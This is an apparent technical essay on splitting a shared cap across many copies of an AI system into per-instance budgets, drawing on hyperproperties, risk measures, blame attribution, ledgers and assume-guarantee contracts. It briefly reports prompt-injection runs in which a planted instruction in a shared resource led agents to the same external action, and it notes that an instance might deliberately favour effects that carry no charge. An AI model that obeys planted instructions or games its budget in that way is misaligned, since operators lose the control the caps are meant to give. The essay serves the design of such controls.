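# Splitting a fleet-wide cap into budgets that each AI instance can be checked against

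## Why separate checks cannot protect a shared limit

Organisations often run many copies of one AI system at once. Each copy works on its own task from its own context (the text and tool results in front of it), and most copies never exchange messages. But some limits apply to their combined total, such as a monthly budget, a quota of requests to an outside service, or a maximum amount of money at risk. These limits are awkward to enforce because it is most natural to check each copy separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for building these systems, describes dozens or hundreds of copies running simultaneously. It recommends capping each copy's steps, tokens and running time, and having the orchestrator (the program that hands out the work) divide an overall budget among them.

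An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, with its own context and actions. The *fleet* is all the instances that count towards the same limit. An action's *charge* is the number of units it counts against that limit, and the *cap*, B, is the most the fleet's charges may total over a stated period. The *budget* of instance i, b_i, is the part of the cap that this instance may use without asking anyone.

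Suppose a fleet of 100 instances shares a daily cap of 1,150 charge units. Each instance needs 10 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a day when an instance needs 14 or 15 is ordinary. The fleet needs 1,000 units on an average day, which leaves 150 to spare. It can exceed the cap without any instance misbehaving. If every instance uses 12 units, only two above its average, the total is 1,200.

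### Six plus six

The failure already appears with two instances and a shared cap of 10, none of which has been used. The first instance checks an action that would use 6, finds that 0 + 6 is at most 10, and goes ahead. The second does the same calculation with the same figures and also goes ahead, which brings the total to 12.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) generalizes this example to any budget of at least 1 shared by two or more agents that each check only their own spending. Some pair of spends will pass these checks individually but exceed the budget together (in database terms, the spends are not "invariant-confluent"). Neither check contains an error, and a more capable model would get the same result because neither instance can see the total. Instances can still overspend when the total is published, since both can read "0 spent" in the same second and then each spend 6. In Heng's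 experiment on a benchmark called TeamBench, most teams overspent even with the live count in view.

In a large fleet, light spenders can be expected to offset heavy ones only if the instances act more or less independently, and copies that respond to the same event do not. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place supplier orders of up to $50,000 under a rate limit. The business that owned them tolerated $250,000 of exposure (roughly, unrecoverable loss) in a trading day. Routine demand used up about 85% of that limit. Then, for 50 of the 1,000 time steps, a price alert made every agent a hundred times as likely to propose a purchase. The local checks approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average.

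The figure of 2.4 depends on parameters that Mohammadi chose, so it is not a forecast for any real fleet. The correlation behind it has some independent support from recorded runs that Mohammadi examined from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents with different tasks encounter the same malicious instruction planted in a shared resource. On average, one such instruction led to the same external action in 84% of the runs that encountered it. In the least affected group, the figure was 48%.

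### Budgets that sum to the cap

Each of Mohammadi's fifty agents had its own cap, but together these caps allowed more exposure than the shared limit of $250,000. If every agent placed one order of the maximum size, the orders would total $2.5 million. Even if three quarters of that were recoverable, which is the simulation's average, $625,000 of exposure would remain.

The remedy is to choose the individual figures so that their sum is at most B. Write s_i for what instance i actually spends. If every instance keeps s_i ≤ b_i, then

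s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N ≤ b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N ≤ B.

The first inequality splits into N separate checks, each of which needs only one instance's record. The second is a single comparison, made once when the budgets are issued. In the two-instance case, a budget of 5 for each instance blocks both spends of 6. In the running example, an equal division gives each instance 11.5 units.

Fixed budgets can block actions that the fleet-wide cap would allow. Suppose the cap is 10 and two instances have budgets of 5 each. If the first needs 6 and the second needs 2, the first cannot act, even though the total would be only 8. Heng notes this drawback, that one agent cannot borrow another's unused share, and compares fixed budgets with a ledger that tracks the total and checks every spend before it takes effect. With a ledger, any instance can use whatever remains under the cap, but every charged action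 in the fleet has to reach the ledger and wait for approval. Local budgets exist to avoid that dependence. Mohammadi's design is a ledger of this kind, and with correctly set charges it kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit.

### Requirements on one run and requirements on many

Which checking methods apply to a cap depends on what kind of requirement it is. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the standard vocabulary. A *trace* is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one execution. If the execution ends, its last state repeats forever, so every trace is infinite. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when every trace the system can produce is in the set. A ban on writing to the network after reading from a file is a trace property, because one can judge each execution without looking at any other.

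A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which systems are acceptable, each taken as a whole, whereas a trace property specifies which individual executions are acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider's example is average response time. A one-second limit on the mean within each execution is a trace property, but the same limit on the mean over all executions is not. Suppose a system has ten executions with one request each. If nine requests take 0.5 seconds and one takes 3, the overall mean is 0.75 seconds and the system passes. If the nine take 0.9 seconds instead, the mean is 1.11 seconds and the system fails. The three-second execution is identical in both cases, so checking it alone cannot determine whether the system passes.

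Whether a fleet's cap is one kind or the other depends on what one takes the system to be.

The whole fleet can be treated as one system. Clarkson and Schneider form the product of n systems by making each state an n-tuple, with one entry per system. A single trace of the 100-instance fleet then records what all 100 instances did at each step that day. Every state in the trace has a running total, and the cap requires that total never to exceed 1,150. The cap is therefore an ordinary trace property. It is also what Clarkson and Schneider call a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it.

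Now suppose the system is the policy, meaning the single program (a trained model with its instructions) whose copies make up the fleet. One instance's day is one trace, and the fleet's day is a collection of 100 traces. The cap is then a hyperproperty, because no list of acceptable single traces can express it. With two instances and a cap of 10, the list has to include a trace that spends 6, since the other instance may spend 0. But if both instances spend 6, both traces pass and the total is again 12.

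This argument concerns the traces that actually occur together. A stronger requirement is that the cap hold even if every copy may produce any trace the policy can generate, in any combination. The worst case is then N copies of the trace that uses the most units, so the cap holds exactly when every possible trace uses at most B/N units. This condition is again a trace property, and it is the same rule as equal budgets of 11.5 units. Clarkson and Schneider note a parallel step for response times, where a maximum for each execution approximates the overall average and makes the requirement an ordinary safety property again. The per-instance rule is stricter than the original cap. If one instance uses 40 units in a day and the other 99 use 10 each, the total of 1,030 is well inside the cap, but the first instance breaks the 11.5-unit rule.

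### Why executions need labels

A set counts identical traces only once, and copies of the same AI often produce identical traces. Suppose all 100 instances receive the same job, take the same steps and spend 12 units each. The set of their traces then has only one member. Adding up the charges over that set gives 12 units, but the fleet has used 1,200.

*Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (Gutsfeld, Ohrem and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same difficulty in a logic for collections of traces. One of its motivating cases is a parallel program in which each thread is a single trace. The collections {a, a, b} and {a, b} are the same set but different multisets, since a multiset records how often each element occurs. The paper attaches a unique index to every element, so that {a, a, b} becomes {(1, a), (2, a), (42, b)} and the two copies of a stay separate. Any indices work as long as they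 are all different. For a fleet, the natural index is the instance's identity, and the total is taken over pairs of instance and trace.

It is easy to drop repeated values by mistake. Even Clarkson and Schneider's formula for the overall mean combines response times with a set union, so, read literally, it counts two requests that both took 0.4 seconds only once. Dropping repeats may distort an average only slightly, but it can completely hide a violation of a cap.

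### Fleets of fixed size and fleets that grow

With labels in place, the cap can be checked mechanically for a fleet of known size. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* when every violation shows up in some finite stretch of at most k traces. They prove that any such requirement on a system S is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of S running side by side. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes the construction for hardware, where a standard checker is run on a circuit made of k copies of the original and a monitor circuit that recognises violations. For the running example, that means 100 copies of the instance and a monitor that adds up their charges.

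The method is sound, but applying it naively is infeasible at this size. If each of the 100 copies could be at any of 12 spending levels, from 0 to 11 units, there would be 12^100 combinations, more than 10^107. Budgets remove the need to check these combinations, since one can check each copy against its own budget and then confirm that the budgets add up to no more than the cap.

Many fleets have no fixed size, because new instances start whenever work arrives. Computer scientists call systems with an unknown number of processes *parameterized*, and *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) cites a result by Apt and Kozen that verifying them is undecidable in general, even when each process is a finite-state machine. Some classes of system, but not all, have a *cut-off*, a small number of processes such that if the system is correct with that many, it is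 correct with any number. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that must never output all k shares of a secret split k ways, whatever k is. Checking that requirement takes more than any fixed number of copies.

Any fixed positive allowance per instance adds up to more than the fleet-wide cap once there are enough instances. At 11.5 units each, 100 instances can reach exactly 1,150 and 101 can reach 1,161.5, so a successful check at 100 instances doesn't show that 101 will stay within the cap. In Mohammadi's simulation, with the same local rules and overall limit, ten agents were safe, but fifty averaged 2.4 times the limit, two hundred 9.7 times and a thousand 48 times.

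The sum of the budgets must stay fixed, so the allowance per instance has to vary. A new instance must receive its budget from units that no other instance holds. If there are none, it starts with a budget of zero.

An instance that stays within b_i therefore protects the cap only if the rest of the fleet also meets certain conditions. Engineers write this division of responsibility as an assumption and a guarantee, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses the standard form. The *assumption* is a condition that a component's surroundings must meet, and the *guarantee* is what the component delivers whenever that condition holds. For an instance in the running example, the assumption is that the budgets in force sum to at most 1,150 and that no other instance draws on this one's share. The guarantee is that the instance's own charges for the day total at most b_i.

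## Stating the cap so that it can be divided

Guaranteeing that each instance stays within its budget b_i protects the fleet only if the total charged across all instances is at least as large as the quantity the cap limits. A designer therefore has to decide how much each action counts against a budget before setting the budgets.

Let T be the fleet's true total, which may depend on what all the instances do together. A *charge function* gives each instance i a number c_i, never negative, that depends only on that instance's own trace. It is *sound* for the cap if, for every combination of traces that can occur together,

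T ≤ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N.

If every instance also keeps c_i ≤ b_i, and the budgets sum to at most B, then T is at most B. Setting c_i too high leaves part of the cap unused, and setting it too low can let T exceed B.

The same condition applies to banks. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) considers a regulator who sets each branch's capital according to that branch's own risk. The bank as a whole is sure to have enough capital only if its total risk never exceeds the sum of its branches' risks, a property called *sub-additivity*.

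### Counts and money

Caps on requests, tokens and payments are easy to divide because the fleet's total is the sum of what the instances use. For some other counts, the instances' charges add up to more than the true total, which is safe. For example, if the cap limits how many different customers the fleet emails in a day, two instances that email the same customer add 2 to the charges but only 1 to the true count.

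A spending cap is harder to divide when instances raise each other's costs. Suppose a supplier's price rises with demand, so that Q items ordered in a day cost Q dollars each, or Q² dollars in all. An instance that orders 10 items alone pays $100. Two instances that order 10 each pay $400 between them, so counting $100 against each one's budget misses half the bill. The designer can instead cap the fleet at 20 items a day, which keeps the daily bill at or below $400 and can be divided among instances because the fleet's item count is the sum of theirs.

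If nobody knows an action's cost until it is over, the safe charge is the maximum it could be. (How to estimate that maximum for a call to a model is a matter for the section on checking one instance.)

### Expected harm

Some caps concern things that may or may not happen, such as leaking a customer's data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, state a limit of this kind for a whole fleet. Before each step, an enforcement component outside the agents evaluates a set of policies. Policy j returns π_j, the probability that the proposed step violates it, given what the agent has done so far. The component combines these into a score for the step,

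v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)(1 − π_3)…,

which stands for the probability of violating at least one policy. A task's score, v_T, is the value of v at the task's last step. The fleet should then do as much useful work as it can, subject to

E[sum of v_T over all tasks of all agents] ≤ B.

By Kaptein and colleagues' reading, B = 0.1 means that the organization tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment.

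A limit on an expectation can be divided among instances because expectations add whether or not the quantities are independent. If two instances cause harms X and Y, the average of X + Y over all their joint outcomes equals the average of X plus the average of Y. With 100 instances and a fleet-wide cap of B = 0.1 expected violations, each instance can have a budget of 0.001. Kaptein and colleagues leave open which tasks to stop when the fleet's budget runs out. Dividing the cap gives one answer, which is to stop each instance when it has used up its own share.

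The last-step score v_T is a weak choice of charge because it can miss a violation earlier in the task. Kaptein and colleagues regard it as covering the whole task, since every policy takes the earlier steps into account. But their example policy against data leaks returns a positive score only for a step that sends data outside the organization. If a task sends a sensitive file and then finishes with a local step, that policy's last score is zero. Adding up the scores of all the steps that run would avoid this.

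A cap on the expected number of violations also only loosely limits the chance of many violations in one day. *Markov's inequality* states that if X is never negative, then P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a, because the outcomes with X ≥ a alone contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a) to the average. So if the fleet's expected number of violations is 0.1 a day, the chance of ten or more in one day may be as high as 0.01. For 100 independent instances with a violation probability of 0.001 each, that chance is only about 2 × 10^-17. But suppose that on one day in 100 a shared event makes ten instances, picked at random, violate a policy. The chance of ten violations in a day is now exactly 0.01, but each instance's probability is still 0.001, so checking each instance's expectation cannot distinguish this fleet from the independent one.

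A designer who worries about bad days can count that risk directly against each instance's budget, but the choice of measure matters. *Value at risk* at the 5% level is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases. Acerbi and Tasche point out that it is not sub-additive, meaning that the value for a group can exceed the sum of its members' values. Suppose each of two independent instances has a 4% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Each one's value at risk is 0, because the worst 5% of cases still include some with no harm. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is 7.84%, so the pair's value at risk is 100, even though the individual values add up to 0.

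*Expected shortfall*, which Acerbi and Tasche recommend instead, is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. In the same example it is 80 for each instance and about 103 for the pair, below the sum of 160. Capping it also gives a stronger guarantee than capping the plain expectation. If the fleet's expected shortfall at 5% is at most B, the total exceeds B in at most 5% of cases, because otherwise all of the worst 5% would lie above B, and so would their average.

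This guarantee can be much stricter than necessary. For the 100 instances with a violation probability of 0.001 each, the expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of cases is 1 violation per instance, so the charges sum to 100. That matches the fleet's true expected shortfall if all the violations happen together, but if the instances are independent, the true figure is about 2.

### Failure probability

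Sometimes a single failure is one too many, and the cap limits the chance that any instance fails at all. Let F_i be the event that instance i fails during the period, and let X be the number of instances that fail. At least one failure means X ≥ 1, so Markov's inequality with a = 1 gives

P(at least one failure) ≤ E[X] = P(F_1) + P(F_2) + … + P(F_N).

This is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality. It does not assume that failures are independent. If each of 100 instances fails with probability at most 10^-5, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10^-3, however the failures are correlated.

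Control engineers use the bound to divide limits on risk. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces one joint limit with individual limits that sum to it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this idea to Ono and Williams and compares it to dividing a resource. The shares need not be equal. Twenty instances with riskier work could have 3 × 10^-5 each and the other eighty 5 × 10^-6 each, and the total would still be 10^-3.

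The alternative is to multiply survival probabilities. For 100 instances this gives 1 − (1 − 10^-5)^100, or about 9.995 × 10^-4, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If no two instances ever fail together, the true figure is 10^-3. The sum is barely more conservative than the product when probabilities are this small, but the product can be badly wrong when they are larger. Kaptein and colleagues' step score multiplies in this way across policies, so two policies that each have a 0.5 probability of being violated give 0.75, even though the true probability is 1 if every such step violates exactly one of them.

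Assuming that failures are independent does more damage when somebody relies on them not coinciding. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did. When they simulated having several programs vote on each answer, three programs from the same model achieved only 27% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and five achieved 24%.

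Research on questions with numerical or multiple-choice answers supports the same conclusion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in two answers to an estimation question had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 when the answers came from the same model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models than among weaker ones. These results concern programs and answers, so the exact figures may not apply to the actions of a deployed fleet, but they do make independence a poor default assumption for copies of one model.

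Correlation makes the union bound overly conservative, but the bound still holds, as *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes. If a single event with probability 10^-5 causes all 100 instances to fail, the chance of any failure is also 10^-5, a hundredth of the 10^-3 given by the union bound.

But each instance's figure has to include shared causes of failure. Suppose an instance fails with probability 10^-5 on an ordinary day. On one day in 1,000, the whole fleet encounters a planted instruction like those in the runs that Mohammadi examined, and each instance follows it 84% of the time. Each instance's daily probability of failure is then about 8.5 × 10^-4, and the union bound for the fleet rises to 0.085. A designer who knows about the shared event can get a much tighter bound by counting it once for the whole fleet. The event contributes at most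 0.001 and ordinary failures at most 0.001, for a total of at most 0.002.

### Impact on the world

Harm can also come from combining actions that are harmless separately, and this is the hardest case to divide. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, give the example of warehouse robots carrying large shelves. One robot causes no problem, but several at once block a narrow corridor that people need.

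*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a setup that someone might create on purpose, in which two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid and each supplies one of the two coordinates. The design judges each AI's impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each AI counts as having a low impact, yet together they deflect the asteroid. Deflecting the asteroid is good, but a harmful joint effect could pass the same test.

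Now suppose that 30 units of damage occur whenever at least two of three instances act, and that all three act. An instance's *marginal contribution* is the damage that would disappear if it alone had held back. The other two would still have caused all 30 units, so every marginal contribution is zero and the charges account for none of the damage. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, similarly observe that marginal contribution can distribute very little blame when a better outcome would have required several agents to coordinate.

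The *Shapley value* averages an instance's contribution over every order in which the instances might have acted. Here the second to act always triggers the damage. Each instance comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 10. Shapley values always sum to the total damage, but they depend on which instances acted. If only two act, the damage is still 30 and their Shapley values are 15 each. An instance therefore cannot work out its charge from its own trace. If the designer fixes the charge at 10 in advance and two instances act, their charges will total 20 units for 30 units of damage.

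*Worst-case charging* gives each instance a fixed charge, set high enough to cover the damage whichever instances act. The charges of any two instances must sum to at least 30. Adding this condition over the three pairs gives at least 90 and counts each charge twice, so the three charges must sum to at least 45. If the charges are equal, the smallest possible charge is 15. When all three instances act, their recorded total is then 15 units more than the true damage.

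No fixed charges can avoid this excess. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that give every group at least its own value and sum exactly to the value of the whole. The core can be empty, as *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) notes, and it is empty here because giving every group at least its own value requires a total of 45, while the whole is worth 30. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) studies the smallest addition to the value of the whole that makes such a division possible, which is 15 here.

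A cruder worst-case rule charges each instance the most it could add to the damage of any group, here 30. The rule is always sound, because as a group grows one member at a time, each new member adds no more than its charge.

| Charging rule | Total charge if two act | Total charge if three act |
|---|---|---|
| True damage | 30 | 30 |
| Marginal contribution, worked out afterwards | 60 | 0 |
| Shapley value, worked out afterwards | 30 | 30 |
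| Shapley value fixed in advance at 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Smallest sound fixed charge, 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Largest possible addition, 30 | 60 | 90 |

Only the two worst-case rules are sound for budgets that each instance can check alone. Shapley values suit accounting after the event, when somebody knows who acted. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method also needs an overview of the group, because a central monitor estimates the penalty for the robots' joint plan and splits it according to how far each robot could have reduced it. The robots then replan with these penalties. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge that the penalties are based on the original plan, so side effects may persist once the robots change what they do.

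Methods for assigning blame may also err in the wrong direction for a cap. Triantafyllou and colleagues consider it desirable that the total blame never exceed the harm, but a cap needs charges that add up to at least the harm.

Worst-case charging can use up far more of the cap than the true damage would. If damage D requires at least k instances to act, charging each instance D/k is enough, but when N instances act, the total charge is N/k times the true damage. With k = 2 and N = 100, the total charge is 50 times the true damage. This matters less if the purpose is to prevent the damage altogether. In the example with three instances, the cap must then be below 30. A charge of 15 allows exactly one instance to act, which is the most that can act safely.

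### Fixed, sliding and lifetime windows

Every cap also needs a period. The running example has a daily cap of 1,150 units. If all budgets reset at midnight, the fleet can use 1,150 units at 23:59 and another 1,150 at 00:01, for a total of 2,300 in two minutes without a violation. Within these budgets, the fleet can use at most twice the cap in any 24 hours, because 24 hours overlap at most two calendar days.

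Shorter windows reduce the excess. With an hourly cap of 1,150/24, or about 48 units, the total over any 24-hour span is at most about 1,198, because the span overlaps at most 25 clock hours. But each instance's equal share is then less than half a unit an hour, so an instance that needs 6 units at once can never act.

A *sliding window* removes the excess by requiring that, at every moment, the charges over the previous 24 hours are within the cap. It can be divided in the same way as a fixed window. If each instance stays within b_i over every 24-hour span, the fleet stays within B over every 24-hour span. The instances' clocks must run at the right speed but don't have to agree on the time, as they do with fixed windows, where an instance that resets at noon can use 2b_i within one calendar day. The drawback is that the checker has to store the time of each charge, and units become available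 again only as old charges pass out of the window.

A *lifetime budget* never resets, so it suits harm that accumulates permanently. The daily cap of 1,150 allows 419,750 units a year. A lifetime budget of 419,750 would keep the total from ever exceeding that amount, but it would also let the fleet use all of it on the first day. Controlling both the rate and the total requires both a daily cap and a lifetime budget. Fixed windows are still the natural choice when an external limit resets on a schedule, such as a service quota that resets at midnight.

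A probability also needs a stated period. A failure probability of 10^-3 a day can add up to 0.365 over a year, by the union bound. Kaptein and colleagues' phrase "at any moment" does not specify the period their budget covers. If B = 0.1 applies to each day, the fleet may complete an average of 36.5 violating tasks a year, whereas if it applies to the fleet's whole life, the average is 0.1 in total.

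### Recorded charges and real effects

A checker works from recorded charges, which can differ from what happens in the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) analyses this gap for a system in which an AI agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof shows that the agreed constraints will hold in every case the model of the tool allows. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions about the system, the constraints then hold at every instant, even if the agent is malicious.

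The proofs at this stage concern only the recorded state. Safety in the world requires two further conditions. *Fidelity* means that the record remains a valid description of the world as both change. *Adequacy* means that whenever the record meets the constraints, any world it validly describes is safe.

Their payment ledger is an example in which both conditions can hold. For each payment j, the Airlock first records a reservation r_j. Only then does it ask the payment provider for an instruction with a spending limit u_j, such as a single-use virtual card. The merchant eventually charges an amount a_j. At every moment,

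a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j.

Adding this up over all payments shows that real spending never exceeds the recorded reservations. A new payment of up to q can go ahead only if the existing reservations plus q are at most B, so real spending stays within B too. The Airlock must record each reservation before the merchant can charge the card. If it recorded the payment only when the receipt arrived, the merchant could charge the card while the ledger had nothing to cover it.

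The Airlock never removes or lowers a ledger entry, because a merchant may charge late. The ledger therefore works as a lifetime budget. Adapting it to a sliding window would require keeping each entry until at least 24 hours after its card can no longer be charged.

Whether a_j ≤ u_j holds depends on the provider, because the proof about the record does not establish it. If the provider lets merchants exceed a card's limit by 10%, a fleet that has reserved all 1,150 units can spend 1,265, and every proof it submitted is still valid. To remedy this, Ciliberto and colleagues record the limit plus the tolerance. The other inequality, u_j ≤ r_j, depends on keeping the provider's credentials where only the Airlock can use them.

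Some effects continue after the action that started them. For an agent that runs cloud computing jobs, Ciliberto and colleagues require that the bill so far, plus the cost of the running jobs during the time needed to stop them, is at most the cap, B. Suppose the bill stands at 1,000 units under a cap of 1,150, and the running jobs together cost 2 units a minute and take up to 30 minutes to stop. They could add 60 units to the bill before they stop, which leaves 90 for further work.

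Adequacy can fail even if every entry in the record is accurate. A ledger of payments omits the emails an instance sends, and an instance might deliberately favour effects that carry no charge. Charges based on probability can also be inadequate if the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Kaptein and colleagues describe their framework as an approximation, not a rigorous guarantee, until somebody has checked the scores against actual rates of violation. Their reference implementation treats the scores as measures of severity. If the true probabilities are three times the scores, a fleet at its limit of 0.1 has 0.3 expected violations.

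Ciliberto and colleagues develop their system for one agent under one contract. With 100 separate ledgers, the same addition works only if every real charge is covered by an entry in at least one of them. A subscription fee on a shared account would be missing from all 100, because no instance incurs it through its own actions.

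## Writing the contracts and proving that they add up

Once every action has a sound charge, the remaining task is to prove that the fleet stays under its cap if each instance stays within its local limit. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theory of contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. It was written for designers of complex systems and applies the theory to timing in car software, among other things. A fleet needs the full theory only when its instances affect one another's charges, since otherwise the proof takes one line.

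### Contracts as sets of behaviours

The definitions below come from *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023). A *behaviour* is one complete record of what might happen, such as everything all the instances in a fleet do in a day. A *property* is a set of behaviours, such as all the days on which instance 7 uses at most 11.5 units. A *component* is also a set of behaviours, the ones it can take part in. When two components run together, only the behaviours that both allow can occur, so the combination M_1 ‖ M_2 is the intersection M_1 ∩ M_2.

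A *contract* is a pair of properties, C = (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. An *environment* for C is any component whose behaviours all lie in A. An *implementation* of C is any component M that produces only behaviours in G when it runs with such an environment. Writing ¬A for the behaviours outside A, this condition is the same as

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

So on a day when the assumption fails, an instance meets its contract whatever it does. Adding all of ¬A to G therefore doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. A contract with this addition is in *canonical form*, and the rules for combining contracts apply to that form.

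One contract *refines* another if it is at least as hard to meet. In canonical form, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when its assumption is weaker (A′ ⊆ A) and its guarantee is stronger (G ⊆ G′). For example, "use at most 10 units, whatever the others do" refines "use at most 11.5 units, provided the others stay within their budgets". Any instance that meets the stricter contract can be used wherever the design requires the looser one.

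The *parallel composition* of two contracts describes what their implementations achieve together:

C_1 ‖ C_2 = ((A_1 ∩ A_2) ∪ ¬(G_1 ∩ G_2), G_1 ∩ G_2).

The combined guarantee consists of both guarantees. The combined assumption can be weaker than the two assumptions together, because one component's guarantee may supply part of what the other assumes. Composition also preserves refinement, so replacing one contract with a refinement of it gives a new composition that refines the old one. An operator who upgrades the model behind one instance therefore has to recheck only that instance against its contract.

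### When the proof is only addition

Earlier, instance i's assumption had two parts: the budgets in force sum to at most B, and no other instance draws on this one's share. The sum is a fact about the numbers that the operator issued, and one comparison settles it. The operator can settle the other part by recording every charge against the instance that acted. Neither then depends on how the other instances behave, which leaves the contract

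C_i = (all behaviours, c_i ≤ b_i).

The fleet's contract is (all behaviours, T ≤ B), where T is the true total. Composing the N instance contracts gives a contract that still has no assumption and guarantees c_i ≤ b_i for every instance. Since the charges are sound and the budgets sum to at most B, this guarantee implies T ≤ B by the same sums as before. The composition therefore refines the fleet's contract.

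This argument is only addition, and contract notation contributes only the rule about replacing one instance at a time. The simplicity is an advantage because the argument holds however the instances' actions are related. Even if a price alert like the one Mohammadi simulated made all 100 instances act in the same second, the total would still be at most 1,150.

### Instances that make work for each other

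Assumptions begin to matter when one instance's charge depends on what another does. Suppose two instances share a cap of 20 writes to a database. Each makes up to 6 writes for its own task and up to 2 more for every request it receives from the other. The number of writes is unlimited unless the number of requests is limited. Each instance therefore gets a contract under which it sends at most 2 requests, provided it has received at most 2.

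If both instances send at most 2 requests, each makes at most 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 writes, so the total is at most 20. But this reasoning is circular: each instance limits its requests because the other does.

The composition formula does not break this circle. Let P_1 be the set of days on which instance 1 sends at most 2 requests, and P_2 the same for instance 2. The contracts are (P_2, P_1) and (P_1, P_2), and in canonical form their guarantees are P_1 ∪ ¬P_2 and P_2 ∪ ¬P_1. These two sets overlap on the days when both instances keep to the limit and on the days when neither does. If each sends 3 requests, each has also received 3, so both contracts hold and each instance may make 12 writes, for a total of 24. The combined assumption is P_1 ∪ P_2, which excludes exactly the days when both go over, but somebody still has to show that those days cannot happen.

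The order of events rules them out. Divide the day into steps, and let s_i(t) and r_i(t) be the numbers of requests that instance i has sent and received by the end of step t. Suppose a request takes at least one step to arrive, so r_1(t+1) ≤ s_2(t) and r_2(t+1) ≤ s_1(t). Suppose also that the contract applies at every step, so s_i(t) ≤ 2 whenever r_i(t) ≤ 2. We can prove by induction on t that neither instance ever sends more than 2 requests.

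- At t = 0, neither instance has sent anything.
- Suppose both have sent at most 2 by step t. Then r_1(t+1) ≤ s_2(t) ≤ 2, so instance 1's assumption holds at step t+1, and its contract gives s_1(t+1) ≤ 2. The same argument with the instances swapped gives s_2(t+1) ≤ 2.

Each instance therefore receives at most 2 requests and makes at most 10 writes. The total stays within 20 at every step, not only at the end of the day.

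The proof relies on the delay between sending and receiving. If requests arrived within the same step, both instances could send 3 in the first step, and each would be excused by the 3 it had just received. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* closes this gap by changing the contract so that the guarantee must remain true at least one step longer than the assumption does. Both instances would then have to respect the limit in the first step, before either had received anything, so sending 3 would break both contracts.

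The same paper explains why the obvious form of the contract, "the assumption implies the guarantee", is too weak when it applies to a whole execution. A component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if its environment breaks the assumption later. For example, instance 1 might send 3 requests in the morning, having received none. Instance 2 is then free of its own limit and sends 3 back in the afternoon. Instance 1 has now received 3 requests that day, so it satisfies a contract about daily totals, even though it would have broken a contract that applies at every step in the morning.

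Even the correct version is fragile, because a fault in one instance loosens the limit on the other. If a bug makes instance 1 send 10 requests, instance 2 can make 26 writes, more than the whole cap, without breaking its contract. A designer can avoid this by having each instance refuse every request after the second. Each then makes at most 10 writes whatever the other does, and the proof again needs only addition. Instances will sometimes refuse a reasonable third request even when the cap has room for it, but this is usually worth accepting for a cap that matters.

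### Why the circular argument can fail for liveness

*A Logical View of Composition* gives the general pattern. If process 1 satisfies "M_2 implies M_1" and process 2 satisfies "M_1 implies M_2", then the two together satisfy both M_1 and M_2, provided that M_1 and M_2 are safety properties and some additional conditions hold. The rule is not valid in general.

If either process ever breaks a guarantee of this kind, there must be a first violation. Both guarantees held until then, so each process's assumption also held, and its contract required it to keep its guarantee for one more step. A first violation is therefore impossible, which means that neither process ever breaks its guarantee.

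A *liveness* property requires that something eventually happens, so there is no first moment at which it is violated. Suppose each of two instances has a contract to return its unused budget eventually, provided the other eventually does the same. If both wait forever, each one's assumption is false, so both satisfy their contracts even though neither returns any budget.

Adding a deadline turns this promise into a safety property. Suppose each instance must return its unused budget by step 100, unless the other has already missed that deadline. Neither can have missed it by step 99, so both must return their budgets in time.

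In their earlier *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport trace the difficulty to circularity, since each component has to behave correctly only when its environment does, and each is part of the others' environments. According to the history in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Misra and Chandy introduced this style of reasoning for the safety properties of distributed systems. Stark later gave a rule for liveness properties without circular dependencies, and McMillan gave one that allows them. A cap on charges is a safety property, so the simple induction is enough. Promises to lend or return budget need either deadlines or one of the more elaborate rules.

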